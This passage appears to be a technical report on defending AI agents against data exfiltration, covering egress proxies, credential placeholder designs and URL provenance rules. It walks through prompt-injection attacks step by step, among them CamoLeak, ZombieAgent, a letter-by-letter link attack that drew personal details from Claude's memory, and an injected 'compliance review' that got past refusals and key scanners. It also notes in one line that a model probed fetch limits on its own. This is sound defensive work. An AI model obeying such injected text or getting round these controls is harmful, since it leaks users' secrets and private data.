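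These headers have no common standard. Cato Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)* lists different ones for ChatGPT and Claude, and an administrator has to configure each service separately. A service that doesn't support the feature will ignore any header the proxy adds.

#### Methods and paths

Limiting HTTP methods suits hosts from which the agent only downloads, such as package registries, because installing a package mostly uses GET and publishing one doesn't. The limit doesn't suit an API that runs a model, because each prompt is in the body of a POST request. Git also uses POST when it downloads a project over HTTPS, so banning POST can stop an agent from copying code it is allowed to read. The limit also doesn't stop every leak, because the pre-filled Google Forms link that PromptArmor describes works through GET.

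Path rules can separate these operations. For example, a proxy could let Cowork send prompts to the model but block requests to the Files API. Git's downloads and uploads use different paths, so a rule can allow one without the other. In the Nx attack, the malware used one API path to create the repository and another to write the file, and a proxy could have blocked both.

Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes how to write such rules for Vercel Sandbox. A rule can select requests by path, method, query parameters or headers, and the firewall decrypts traffic only for domains that have such rules. The firewall applies only the first rule that matches a request. In one example, it permits POST requests to paths that begin with "/v1/" and adds an API key to them. Under a final rule, it returns an error for every other request to that domain.

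The final rule is easy to forget, because a developer who wrote a rule for one path might assume that the firewall blocks the others. Vercel warns that "matchers alone never block traffic". Without the final rule, a request that matches no other rule still goes to the approved domain, but without the key. An attacker could then have the agent call an upload path with the attacker's own key, as in the Cowork leak.

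Path rules also take more work to maintain than a list of domains. Someone has to learn which paths each tool uses, and an update to the tool or the service can make the list out of date. If the list permits a broad prefix such as "/v1/", it may also allow upload features that the service adds later.

#### Repositories and storage buckets

A proxy can usually limit an agent to one repository by checking the path of each request, because GitHub's web addresses and much of its API include the names of the owner and the repository. A strict list of allowed repositories would block requests to create a new one, since they don't name an existing repository. GitHub also has a second API, GraphQL, which receives all requests at a single address with the details in the body, so the proxy has to parse the body or block GraphQL altogether.

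If the permitted repository is public, an agent could leak a secret by pushing it there or posting it in a comment, even though the account, path and repository are all correct. The agent's access to a public repository has to be read-only if the sandbox contains anything private. A person or a trusted program can then publish the finished work.

Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, recommends allowing one cloud storage area, or bucket, instead of a provider's whole network. On Amazon's storage service, the bucket's name can be part of the domain, in which case allowing that exact domain may be enough. If the name is in the path, the proxy has to decrypt the request to read it. Buckets on shared machines may also be open to domain fronting, which Vercel's firewall can prevent by rewriting the Host header on every request.

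#### Size and time

A limit on upload size is the easiest of these rules to apply because a proxy can count bytes without decrypting anything. It could stop an agent from sending a large archive or a customer database, but it does little to protect short secrets such as access keys. A limit on each request also fails if the agent splits a file into pieces, so the proxy has to count the total bytes uploaded during the session.

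A limit on how much data an agent can send is hardest to set for the model's own API. Coding agents routinely send the model long files and command output, and a stolen document may be no larger. A low limit would cause few problems for uploads to a package registry, because the agent should send almost nothing there.

A company can also limit how long a destination is available. By default, Codex's cloud version allows network access only during the setup phase. In a job that Tuttle describes, the sandbox later regains access briefly, but only to the place where it must deliver its results. Vercel's sandboxes allow such changes without a restart. With access limited this way, an injected instruction read mid-job could no longer make the agent publish a package, but it could still affect the final delivery, when the agent has both the private data and somewhere to send it.

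## Credentials hidden behind placeholders

The Nx script could steal GitHub tokens because they were on the victims' machines in readable form. An agent can often work without holding a token. It writes a placeholder, such as a variable name or a dummy value, and another program replaces it with the secret. How well this protects the secret depends on where the replacement happens and which requests qualify for it.

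### Where the secret enters the request

The simplest placeholder is a shell variable. An agent can write a curl command with `$GITHUB_TOKEN` in the Authorization header, which keeps the token itself out of the model's output. But the shell substitutes the real token inside the sandbox, where any program can print it, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection can read the secret with one more command.

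A credential hidden from the shell may still be readable elsewhere. Microsoft found this problem in the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub's automated jobs. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets*, an injected request disguised as a compliance review got the agent to open a system file that lists a process's environment variables. The agent could read an Anthropic API key there because the protection around shell commands didn't cover its file-reading tool. The request also had the model trim characters from the key, which helped the attack get past the model's refusals and scanners that look for keys by their pattern.

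A credential proxy replaces placeholders with real credentials outside the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, `$GITHUB_TOKEN` holds a placeholder, so when the shell expands the variable, the request leaves with the placeholder in its header. The proxy decrypts the request, swaps in the real token and forwards the request. An agent that prints the variable gets only the placeholder.

Other credential proxies add the header themselves, so the agent doesn't have to write one. Cloudflare (2026) shows a short program outside the sandbox that sets an authentication header on each outgoing request, and Vercel's firewall can add or replace headers for a chosen domain. Infisical, which makes secrets-management software, supports both added headers and placeholders. It explains that an agent needs a placeholder when a service expects the credential somewhere other than a header, as Telegram does with the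 token in the URL's path. Some programs also won't run without something that looks like a key, and agents often won't attempt the request without one.

If the attacker supplies a key, as in the Cowork leak, a proxy that overwrites the Authorization header replaces that key with the user's, so an uploaded file ends up in the user's own account. A proxy that only looks for placeholders finds none and may forward the attacker's key unchanged. Overwriting one header can still fail, because some services accept a key in several places. The Cowork repair avoids both problems by rejecting any request without the session's own token.

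### One GitHub token, five designs

Suppose an agent uses a GitHub token to work on a private repository called example/app. An issue contains a hidden instruction to steal the token, but the sandbox holds only a placeholder. Whether the theft succeeds depends on when the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.

Each request has a host *h*, a method *m* and a path *p*. The placeholder appears in some field *f*, such as a particular header, a query parameter or the body. For each secret *s*, the operator defines a set *B(s)* of permitted combinations, and the proxy replaces the placeholder only if

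(*h*, *m*, *p*, *f*) ∈ *B(s)*

For any other combination, the proxy refuses the request or leaves the placeholder unchanged. An attacker looks for a combination inside *B(s)* that reveals the secret or uses it to cause harm.

| Design | *B(s)* for the GitHub token | What the injected agent achieves | What the attack exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any host | Every combination | The attacker's server receives the real token | Host |
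| 2. One host | api.github.com, with any method, path and field | A public comment contains the real token | Field |
| 3. One header | As above, but only the Authorization header | The token stays hidden, but the agent can make any API call it permits | Method and path |
| 4. Method and path | As above, but only GET requests under /repos/example/app/ | The agent can read the repository, and gets the token only if GitHub returns it | Response |
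| 5. Cleaned responses | The same set | The agent can read the repository | The access that the task requires |

#### Any host

If nothing restricts where an agent can send data, it can send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy will replace it with the real token, which the agent itself never sees. An egress allowlist limits the destinations, but every listed site can still receive the token.

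Claude Code's placeholder feature, which Anthropic calls masking, lets the user list the hosts that may receive each secret in a setting called `injectHosts`. Without that list, the proxy inserts the real value into requests to every domain that the sandbox may contact. In one of Anthropic's examples, a GitHub token goes only to api.github.com, but an npm token has no list, so it can go to any allowed domain.

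Software that doesn't use placeholders can have the same flaw. GitHub's *GHSA-63WH-P5FX-H4VC* (2025) describes how BBOT, a security scanner, could send a user's GitHub key to an attacker's server because it handled URLs unsafely. Version 2.7.0 fixed the problem.

#### One host, any field

If the proxy inserts the token only in requests to api.github.com, a request to the attacker's server carries only a useless placeholder. But the agent can still leak the token by posting a comment that contains the placeholder on a public issue. Because that request goes to api.github.com, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token in both the authentication header and the comment. GitHub then publishes the comment, and the attacker can read the token there.

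Infisical's proxy lets the user choose which parts of a request to search (the path, query, headers or body) and replaces every occurrence of the placeholder in those parts. A user who selected the body for a GitHub token would expose the token to the comment attack.

The same design can leak a secret without an attacker. *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets*, a post about the microsandbox software, describes a monitoring tool that records an agent's requests, including their headers, and uploads the record to a storage service. The record contains many placeholders, and the upload should succeed with all of them unchanged.

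#### One header

Limiting the swap to the Authorization header stops the comment attack, because the placeholder in the comment's text isn't replaced and GitHub doesn't publish request headers. *Secrets Handling*, from the documentation for the virtual-machine sandbox Gondolin, describes a similar default. Gondolin replaces placeholders in headers and, if the user asks, in the query, but never in the body or path.

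Basic authentication, a common login method, encodes the username and password together in base64, so a search of the request header wouldn't find the placeholder. Gondolin decodes the header, replaces the placeholder with the real credential and encodes the header again.

The injected agent can still send GitHub any request, and the proxy will authenticate it. If the token's permissions allow it, the agent could copy the private code to a new public repository, delete a branch or invite the attacker as a collaborator.

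#### Method and path

fnox's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a command-line secrets tool, gives a GitHub rule close to the fourth design. It permits the token only in the Authorization header of GET, POST and PATCH requests to paths under /repos/example/. Creating a repository uses a different path, so fnox refuses that request.

The example still covers any public repository that "example" owns, so an injected agent could post private code there. Allowing only GET requests to one repository would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't open a pull request.

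*Credentials*, from the agent platform Lens, describes a rule that attaches a key only to GET requests under a reports path. A DELETE request to the same host goes out without the key, and the service rejects it. Each Lens rule pairs a method with a path, so an operator can allow reads on many paths and writes on only one. A tool with separate lists of methods and paths would have to allow every listed method on every listed path.

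#### Cleaned responses

A permitted host may send the secret back. For example, a debugging page that returns the headers it received would give the agent the real token, which the agent could then encode and send anywhere the network allows. To prevent this, the proxy searches each response for the secret and replaces it with the placeholder.

dvergr's *Boundary secret injection*, the documentation for an agent framework, calls a single search of this kind "complete" because the agent never holds the real value. That is true only for exact copies. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, which documents a tool for managing settings and secrets, lists many cases that its own search misses. It doesn't search compressed responses, responses larger than 2 MB or responses containing only part of a file. It also misses a copy of the secret that the server has shortened or encoded differently.

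The agent can create some of these conditions itself. For example, it can set a request header that asks the server for a compressed reply, which Varlock doesn't search. Varlock therefore treats the search as an extra precaution and advises users to bind secrets only to hosts they trust not to return them. Ordinary APIs rarely return the secrets they receive.

### Enforcing the binding

A rule that names api.github.com is only useful if the proxy is actually connected to GitHub. Both fnox and Varlock verify the server's TLS certificate before inserting a secret. microsandbox's *Secrets* describes checking both the DNS result and the TLS identity. A rule with a wildcard is less restrictive, because the proxy will send the real secret to any host that matches.

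Redirects can also expose a secret, because dvergr inserts it inside the function that sends the request. If that function follows a redirect automatically, it might send the real key to another host. The documentation lists two remedies as future work: turning off automatic redirects for these requests or repeating the checks at each redirect.

Paths are hard to match because different programs read them differently. If a rule permits everything under /repos/example/, an attacker might write a path that starts there and then uses ".." to move to another owner's repository. fnox refuses such paths. It also refuses encoded slashes when a rule restricts paths, because a server might decode them after the check. This blocks some legitimate requests to GitLab, another code-hosting service, which puts an encoded slash in project names.

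A line break in a secret inserted into a header would end that header early and let the rest of the secret act as a new header. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, therefore rejects secrets that contain line breaks. It also checks values inserted into paths for slashes and "..". NVD's *CVE-2026-65085 Detail* describes a flaw in OpenShell's proxy for model requests, involving improper encoding or escaping of output, that might let an attacker read or alter data. The entry doesn't explain how the attack works or whether it exposes credentials.

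#### Who can change the rules

An attacker who can change where an agent sends its requests can receive the credentials sent with them. *GHSA-H2VW-PH2C-JVWF* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes such a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A settings file inside a project could change the address that OpenClaw used for MiniMax, a model provider. When a user opened a malicious project, OpenClaw sent its requests, including the user's API key, to the attacker's server. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw, and OpenClaw now prevents project files from overriding provider keys or its own runtime controls.

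Claude Code avoids this problem by accepting masking rules only from the user, an administrator or the command that starts it. It ignores masking rules in a project's own settings files, which a stranger may have written. Varlock does not reload its rules at the agent's request, but it detects the agent by markers that the agent can remove.

#### What to do with a misplaced placeholder

When a placeholder appears somewhere it shouldn't, some proxies forward it unchanged because it is useless to the recipient. Gondolin blocks the request if it is going to the wrong host, and dvergr raises an error.

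A blocked request can warn the operator of an attack. Apart from logs and session records, there is little reason to send a GitHub placeholder anywhere but GitHub, so an attempt to send it elsewhere suggests that something in the sandbox is trying to steal the token. *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* gives the example of an install script that tries to send an npm token to an unknown host during a build. Blocking the request protects the token, but the post argues that nobody can trust the build's output afterward. Ending the job and discarding its files would be safer than letting the agent continue.

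### Using a credential without reading it

Infisical's instructions include a command that looks up which GitHub account is making the request. The command sends only a placeholder, but "GitHub still answers as you". A prompt-injected agent can use the same access for the attacker's purposes.

dvergr's documentation calls this problem "use-not-read". Its examples are running up costs, sending data out through a permitted call and misusing permission to write. In ZenML's tutorial on credential proxies, the agent sends its traffic through a container that holds the token for a wiki and adds the Authorization header. The agent never sees the token, but the proxy authenticates its requests to the wiki whether they serve the user or an attacker.

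In the first Nx attack, a script created a public repository for stolen data. A sandboxed script could have done the same with only a placeholder if the proxy had restricted just the host and header. A rule that also restricted the path would have stopped the script from creating the repository. Even without that rule, the uploaded data would have contained placeholders instead of the tokens that the proxy managed, so the attacker couldn't have used those tokens afterwards to make private repositories public, as happened in the second attack.

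Some credentials can be used to obtain new ones. Amazon's cloud, for example, has a call that creates an access key and returns it in the response. An agent with permission to make that call would receive a working key, and the proxy couldn't remove the key because it wouldn't recognise it. Infisical guards against one version of this. Its proxy can create short-lived credentials for an agent. If the agent's own account also has permission to create them, then by default the command that connects the agent to a deployed proxy won't start.

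People can also share credentials without anyone seeing them. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, an administrator connects outside services to a channel, and Anthropic warns that everyone in the channel can then use those services through Claude. A person with no login for the company's data warehouse may be able to query it by asking Claude. Like Hardy's compiler, Claude then acts with authority that the person making the request doesn't have.

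#### Data without a placeholder

Placeholders don't protect the source code and conversations that the agent has to read. The OpenClaw documentation states that they also don't prevent misuse of an authorised service.

A credential may lack a placeholder if nobody listed it. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to protect, so it masks only the variables and files that the user names. For a file that mixes a secret with other settings, the user can supply a pattern that picks out the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default issues a warning and lets commands on Linux read the real file. Lens points out that a user who pastes a secret into a prompt also leaves it in the agent's conversation history. OpenClaw and fnox can instead show the user a separate page for entering a secret that the agent has asked for.

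Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes the proxy for Hermes, an open-source agent, and acknowledges that a program in the sandbox can bypass the proxy by opening a direct connection. The program can't authenticate over that connection, since it has only a placeholder for the credential, but it can send any file it can read.

### Signatures and logins

A proxy can swap a placeholder for the real secret only if the placeholder appears in the request. With Amazon's cloud services, the client uses the secret key and the contents of the request to compute a signature, then sends the signature instead of the key. If an agent signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace.

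The proxy therefore has to sign the request again with the real key. Anthropic's Agent Proxy, which handles traffic from Claude Tag's sandboxes, does this for addresses under amazonaws.com, according to Anthropic's *Connect a service that isn't in the list*. It can't re-sign requests that the client has signed in chunks. Since version 2.1.221, Claude Code can re-sign ordinary Amazon requests if the user masks both the key and its identifier, but it fails on streaming uploads and on links signed in advance.

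Hermes doesn't re-sign requests, so if the sandbox's settings include Amazon keys or a Google service-account file, the agent has the real credentials. The setup program and status page warn about them, but the proxy starts anyway. Nous Research notes that most developers' laptops have such credentials for unrelated tools, so a user could switch on the proxy and still leave an agent with the credentials for a company's cloud account.

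Some services require a program to log in by exchanging a long-lived secret for a temporary token. If the proxy only replaced the placeholder with the real secret in the login request, the agent would get a real token back. Lens's proxy instead answers the login request itself with a placeholder token, obtains the real token separately, and inserts it in later requests.

### Short-lived and narrow tokens

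A secret may still leak through a mistake in the rules or a response that the proxy fails to clean. fnox can create temporary credentials, which give a thief less time to use them. In its example, a GitLab token for one project lasts an hour. fnox creates it when a matching request first needs it, renews it five minutes before it expires, and revokes it when the agent's command ends.

Infisical likewise gives each agent session its own temporary credential. It recommends a lifetime of at least a few minutes, so that the proxy doesn't have to keep creating new credentials. When Claude Tag contacts a company's own systems, Anthropic uses identity tokens that expire after ten minutes. Those systems must also check which agent a token belongs to, because every Anthropic customer's tokens come from the same issuer. A system that accepted any valid token would have much the same flaw as the API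 in the Cowork leak.

A short token lifetime doesn't prevent misuse from inside the sandbox. The proxy keeps renewing the token while the session lasts, so a prompt-injected agent can always use a valid one through its placeholder. Narrow permissions limit the damage from both theft and misuse inside the sandbox. If a GitHub token can only read one repository, neither a thief nor a prompt-injected agent can use it to write.

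Anthropic advises administrators to create a separate account for Claude in each service and make it read-only where possible, because Claude "can never exceed what the key allows". The service enforces these permissions itself, so they give some protection if the proxy parses a path incorrectly or the agent finds an API that the rules don't cover. Binding in the proxy remains useful for services that offer only full-access keys.

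### When the proxy runs as the same user

Several of these tools run on a developer's own computer, where the agent and the proxy usually run under the same user account. The operating system then lets the agent read almost everything the proxy's owner can, including the place where the real secrets are stored.

fnox's documentation is direct about this. Without a sandbox, an agent can ignore the proxy, read the configuration, or simply run `fnox get`, the command that retrieves a secret. fnox protects its memory from other processes and gives the proxy a random password, but the password is in the agent's own environment. It keeps out other people on a shared machine and does nothing against programs running as the same user. Varlock has the same weakness and says that "a determined agent" can start a process outside the proxy's view and fetch the secrets from their source.

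Both tools offer a sandbox option to separate the agent from the secrets. In fnox's sandbox, the agent can connect only to the proxy and can't read fnox's files or common credential folders, such as those for SSH and AWS. It can still read the rest of the user's home directory, so a key stored in an unusual place remains exposed. On macOS, the agent can also contact the Keychain, Apple's password store. If the sandbox can't start, fnox exits before retrieving any secrets.

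Hermes runs its proxy on the host and the agent's commands in a Docker container, which gives better separation. The placeholder credential doesn't work on the internet, but other containers on Docker's default network can reach the proxy, and one that obtained the placeholder could use it to send authenticated requests to permitted hosts. By default, Hermes doesn't start the agent's container if the proxy isn't running. If a user turns off this check, a container started while the proxy is down receives the real keys.

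### How the implementations compare

| Implementation | What a secret can be bound to | Where the proxy can insert it | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| iron-proxy in Hermes | Hosts | Named headers, plus a query parameter for Google's Gemini | Works only with Docker; doesn't cover signed Amazon requests or Google service accounts |
| fnox | Host, method and path | One header or one query parameter per rule | Needs a sandbox to contain an agent running as the same user |
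| Varlock | Host, method and path | Requests that match the rule | Same-user weakness; misses secrets in compressed or large responses |
| Infisical | Host, port and path prefix | Any chosen part of the request, including the body | Doesn't replace placeholders in compressed bodies or those over 10 MiB |
| OpenClaw | Hosts | Requests to those hosts | A permitted service can return the secret or be misused |
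| Anthropic's Agent Proxy | Hosts, and in some cases path prefixes or read-only methods | Headers, query or body, plus Amazon signatures | Carries only HTTP and HTTPS |

fnox comes closest to the full rule, since one entry can specify the host, method, path and field. In Hermes, each key has a set of hosts and header names, as Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals* explains, which corresponds to the third design. An injected agent there can't extract a model provider's key but can spend the owner's money with it. Infisical has deprecated its proxy, which is also called Agent Proxy, and directs new users to a replacement called Agent Vault.

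Anthropic's Agent Proxy attaches a credential to a request if a rule matches, sends the request without one if the host is only on the allowlist, and otherwise blocks it. Anthropic says an administrator can narrow a credential to one host, one path prefix or read-only methods. But the form for connecting an unlisted service offers path prefixes for only one type of login, so a connection made there with an ordinary API key can't be restricted by path. GitHub access is limited to the repositories the administrator has granted, although git may still be able to clone other public repositories.

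The proxies also differ in what they do with traffic that needs no credential. Agent Proxy, fnox and Hermes refuse unlisted hosts by default. Varlock lets such traffic through without inserting a secret, which protects the secret but still lets the agent send any file in the sandbox to any host. Users who want to protect both have to turn on its strict mode.

The tests these projects describe mostly check that ordinary programs work. fnox's developers sent a placeholder to a real API with curl, wget, Python, Node and Go, and the log showed a successful swap each time. When they removed the proxy settings from Node, it connected directly and the server received only the placeholder. Nous Research has an automated test that runs the real proxy and confirms that it swaps a token. Neither project's tests measure how often an agent succeeds when it tries to steal a secret.

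An operator can try the five attacks with a throwaway token before trusting a proxy with a real one. The proxy should leave the placeholder unchanged when a program in the sandbox sends it to the operator's own server or puts it in a comment on a test repository. A request to a forbidden path should fail. For the last design, the operator can bind the token to a test server that returns every header it receives, then request both uncompressed and compressed replies.

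## Restricting which exact URLs an agent may fetch

An agent that researches questions on the web can't work from a short list of domains. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, saved the search results and pages that agents retrieved for 878 research tasks. The collection held about 42,000 pages from 3,800 domains, too many to review in advance.

Even a tool that only reads pages can leak data through the URLs it requests. A URL provenance rule limits this by letting the agent fetch only addresses that came from an approved source, not ones it composed itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both use such rules but approve different sources.

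### Addresses already in the conversation

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents a page-reading tool that developers can give to Claude. Suppose a malicious page tells Claude to add a customer's name to the attacker's address and open it. The attempt goes as follows:

1. Claude writes a fetch request for the attacker's address with the name attached.
2. The tool looks for that exact URL among the addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.
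3. It finds only the original address, without the name, and refuses the request.

A URL that matches must also be no longer than 250 characters and satisfy any domain list or fetch limit the developer has set. Anthropic's server then retrieves the page and returns its text to Claude.

Ordinary software makes the comparison, so the rule holds even if the model tries to follow the injected instruction. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, tested the same limit in Claude's consumer app with a server that logs requests, and the app did not open URLs that Claude had composed.

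In June 2026, Claude could fetch only URLs that had appeared in the user's messages, in results from tools run by the developer's own program, or in earlier search and fetch results. Anthropic excluded the output of code that Claude runs in Anthropic's containers. Otherwise, Claude could have a script print a URL containing a secret, then fetch that URL. A developer who runs a shell for Claude and returns its output as an ordinary tool result might reopen this gap.

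Willison's main objection is that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, so an attacker's addresses can count as approved. In the Codex example, the address of the attacker's server appears in the GitHub issue. The rule could therefore let the fetch tool visit that server, but not with the commit attached.

Restricting a fetch tool to approved URLs has no effect on curl in a shell. A proxy could apply the same rule to shell traffic if it decrypted each request and the harness gave it the approved URLs, but many programs build URLs in normal use, and those may not be on the list. A package installer, for example, may build a URL from a package's name and version. An agent with both a fetch tool and a shell still needs separate network controls on the shell.

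### Addresses in a public index

OpenAI approves addresses that it has already found on the public web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the check, which covers pages and images that ChatGPT loads automatically:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records the URLs of public pages.
2. When the agent is about to load a URL, the system looks for that exact URL in the crawler's index.
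3. If the URL is there, the agent loads it.
4. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

An address that the crawler found independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain private data from that conversation. The index may include the address of an attacker's page, but it almost certainly doesn't include that address with a customer's name added.

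Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that once a user types a URL, ChatGPT appears to accept it for the rest of that chat. OpenAI applies the protection to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. OpenAI says that when it detects that a request would send something from the conversation to a third party, it can show the user that information before asking for approval.

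The check also stops harmless requests. A page published this morning may not be in the index yet, and a private document shared by link should never be in it. The index also can't hold every address that a site builds from a query, such as the address of a timetable for a particular journey and date. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often such cases interrupt browsing.

The protection also has to cover every product that loads links. OpenAI introduced an earlier version, called `url_safe`, in December 2023, but left it out of some parts of the macOS and iOS apps. Embrace The Red warns that developers of new features may not know the check exists.

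### Redirects and warnings

OpenAI objects to relying on a list of trusted domains for two reasons. First, many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. If the software checks only the initial domain, an attacker can use a link on a trusted site to send the agent to an untrusted one.

Tenable (2025), a security company, demonstrated this against the older `url_safe` check. Bing links its search results through bing.com addresses that redirect to the sites it has found. OpenAI's check accepted these addresses, and ChatGPT displayed images through them. Tenable's advisory listed no fix. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, Tenable's advisory on another flaw, reports that OpenAI later improved the check.

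An egress proxy can check each redirect if all the agent's traffic goes through it. A server redirects a program by returning a new address, and the program then has to send a second request there. The proxy can refuse that request if the address isn't on the allowlist. OpenAI's objection therefore applies to a check that runs only once, before the first request. The proxy can't help if the user's browser loads the link, because the browser's traffic doesn't pass through it.

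OpenAI's second objection is that a strict list produces frequent false alarms, which train people to click through warnings. The approval rates for Claude Code's prompts support this concern. But OpenAI's system can also show a warning for an unknown address, so the objection applies to it too if its index misses many harmless pages. Telling the agent to find another source avoids the problem, but the agent sometimes can't get the page it needs.

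### Spelling out a name with approved links

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how a website could get private information from Claude without Claude composing any URLs. The fetch tool could open links in pages it had already fetched, so whoever wrote a page could add approved addresses by linking to them.

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes the attack, in which Paul built a website for a fictional coffee shop. On the site, he claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user before continuing, and told Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The site had a link for each letter, and each link led to a page with more links, so the server could read the name from the sequence of requests. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made them harder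 for a person to notice.

The server learned the user's name, home city and employer, all of which Claude knew from its memory of earlier conversations. In *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about the attack, dyb notes that Paul had never told Claude his hometown. Claude inferred it from the name of a high-school hackathon.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the fetch tool from opening links found in fetched pages. It didn't pay Paul a bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. The change also prevents Claude from using the tool to follow a link from one page of a manual to the next, unless the user supplies the address or a search returns it. dyb suggests allowing links only on domains that the user has named in the conversation, which would preserve some of this browsing but add a step.

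A detector could also look for rapid visits to one domain in which each address is one character longer than the last, as dyb suggests. Long manuals and series of blog posts can produce similar patterns, so the detector would need other evidence to avoid false alarms. It would also miss an attacker who assigned a random-looking address to each letter.

Any limit on fetching also has to withstand a model that looks for ways around it without an attacker's help, as Anthropic found in October 2026.

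### How much a choice can carry

Paul's attack is an example of an old problem in computer security. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers how to run a program so that it can't pass information to outsiders. One difficulty is the covert channel, which Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* defines as a way of sending information through a mechanism not intended for that purpose. For example, a program could signal to another by varying how heavily it uses a shared computer. Links can be a covert channel too, because they are meant to let a reader choose a page, but the choice can also convey a letter.

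If the agent chooses one of N links and the attacker can see which, the choice carries at most log₂ N bits, or 4.70 bits for 26 links. Sending the 240-bit access token from the earlier DNS example would therefore take at least 52 fetches. If the agent could compose its own URL, it could send the whole token in one request, using 48 characters.

| Addresses available for each choice | Maximum bits per fetch | Fetches for a 240-bit token |
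|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 240 |
| 26, one for each letter | 4.70 | 52 |
| 36, with digits added | 5.17 | 47 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 20 |
| Any address the agent composes | At least 240 | 1 |

A URL rule makes large leaks much slower but still allows short ones. dyb estimates that Paul's site offered 27 links per page (the alphabet and a hyphen) and took about 30 fetches to get the personal details, which is roughly 143 bits. At that rate, leaking a one-megabyte file would take well over a million fetches.

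Limiting the number of fetches further reduces how much data an agent can leak. Anthropic's tool has an optional limit for each API request but sets none by default. With 26 links, five fetches can carry 23.5 bits, enough for five letters. The attack could continue in a later request, so to enforce a firm limit, a developer would have to count fetches across the whole conversation.

#### Limiting repeat visits

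OpenAI's index check would have blocked most of the addresses in Paul's attack, because the site generated new addresses for each spelling. With 27 links per page, the index would need about 387 million pages to cover the six-letter spellings alone.

An attacker can still leak data by reusing a small set of indexed addresses. If 36 pages on a blog are in the index, the attacker can assign a letter or digit to each and use a malicious instruction to make the agent visit them in the order that spells out the data. Embrace The Red says that any fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, and that its owner could extend the code to thousands of pages. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper on the check.

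Embrace The Red proposes two similar limits: refusing to visit the same URL twice in a session, or keeping a temporary copy of each page so that a repeat visit doesn't reach the server. The attacker could then receive each letter only once. With 26 addresses, the letters and their order can convey at most about 90 bits, too few for the 240-bit token. If the requests arrive out of order, as they can when a browser loads images, the attacker learns only which letters appeared, which is at most 26 bits.

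An attacker can avoid both problems by using a different set of URLs for each position in the message. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes such an attack on ChatGPT from before OpenAI published its index rule. ChatGPT could open URLs exactly as provided but could not add anything to them. The attacker's email therefore listed a separate URL for each letter and digit at each position. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with their email, it read the attacker's email and sent private data by opening the URL for each character.

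Radware, a security company, told OpenAI in September 2025 that an improved version of the attack had worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16. If an index check also blocked repeat visits, an attacker using this method would need 1,352 indexed addresses to send the 240-bit token with letters alone (one address for each of 26 letters at each of 52 positions). That is more work than putting one server online, but someone who can publish a website and wait for the crawler could do it.

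### CamoLeak

In June 2025, a researcher at the software security company Legit Security found a similar weakness in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code. The weakness was in GitHub's system for approving image addresses. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates the public disclosure to October 8.

GitHub configures its pages so that browsers load images only from GitHub's own domains. To display an image from another site, GitHub creates an address on its image proxy, Camo, and adds a cryptographic signature. Camo fetches the image only if the signature is valid. Copilot couldn't sign new addresses, so an attacker couldn't leak a secret by having Copilot insert it into an image address.

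Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains how the researcher got around this:

1. The researcher had GitHub create a signed image address for each letter and symbol.
2. A hidden comment in a pull request gave Copilot these addresses and told it to spell out private text with the images.
3. When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, it read private material that the user had permission to see and put the matching images in its answer.
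4. The user's browser requested the images in order, and Camo fetched them from the researcher's server.

Every image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing unusual. The researcher obtained the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. Copilot could also search the user's code for cloud keys and send any it found.

Repeated letters could have been a problem, because the browser or Camo might have reused a cached image instead of requesting it again. The researcher therefore told Copilot to add a new random number to the end of each address. Camo still accepted the addresses, so the signature evidently didn't cover that part. A stricter signature check would have rejected them, but an attacker could still have prepared several signed addresses for each letter.

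Legit Security gave the flaw a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. GitHub reported it fixed on August 14, 2025, after turning off all images in Copilot Chat. That removed the channel, but users can no longer see legitimate images in its answers.

### When the agent isn't spelling anything

In Paul's attack, the website had to persuade Claude to reveal the user's name. Liang and colleagues tested their system, SNOOP, which doesn't have to persuade the agent to reveal anything. It offers the agent several references that look relevant and infers the user's question from which one the agent opens.

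For example, an agent researching why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children might first choose a link about biological mechanisms over one about clinical outcomes. The next page would have separate links about the immune response and the course of the disease. After a few choices, the website's owner has a good idea of the question, although the agent never sent any words from it.

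The researchers first compared six signals that a website could observe. The agent had four possible interests, so identifying the right one required two bits:

| What the website observes | Correct inferences, when the agent gave a signal | Requests per test |
|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent opens | 93.8% | 1.0 |
| Whether it opens a link | 89.6% | 2.0 |
| How many requests it makes | 73.5% | 3.4 |
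| The order of its requests | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| How much data it downloads | 62.4% | 1.3 |
| When it makes a request | 58.6% | 1.6 |

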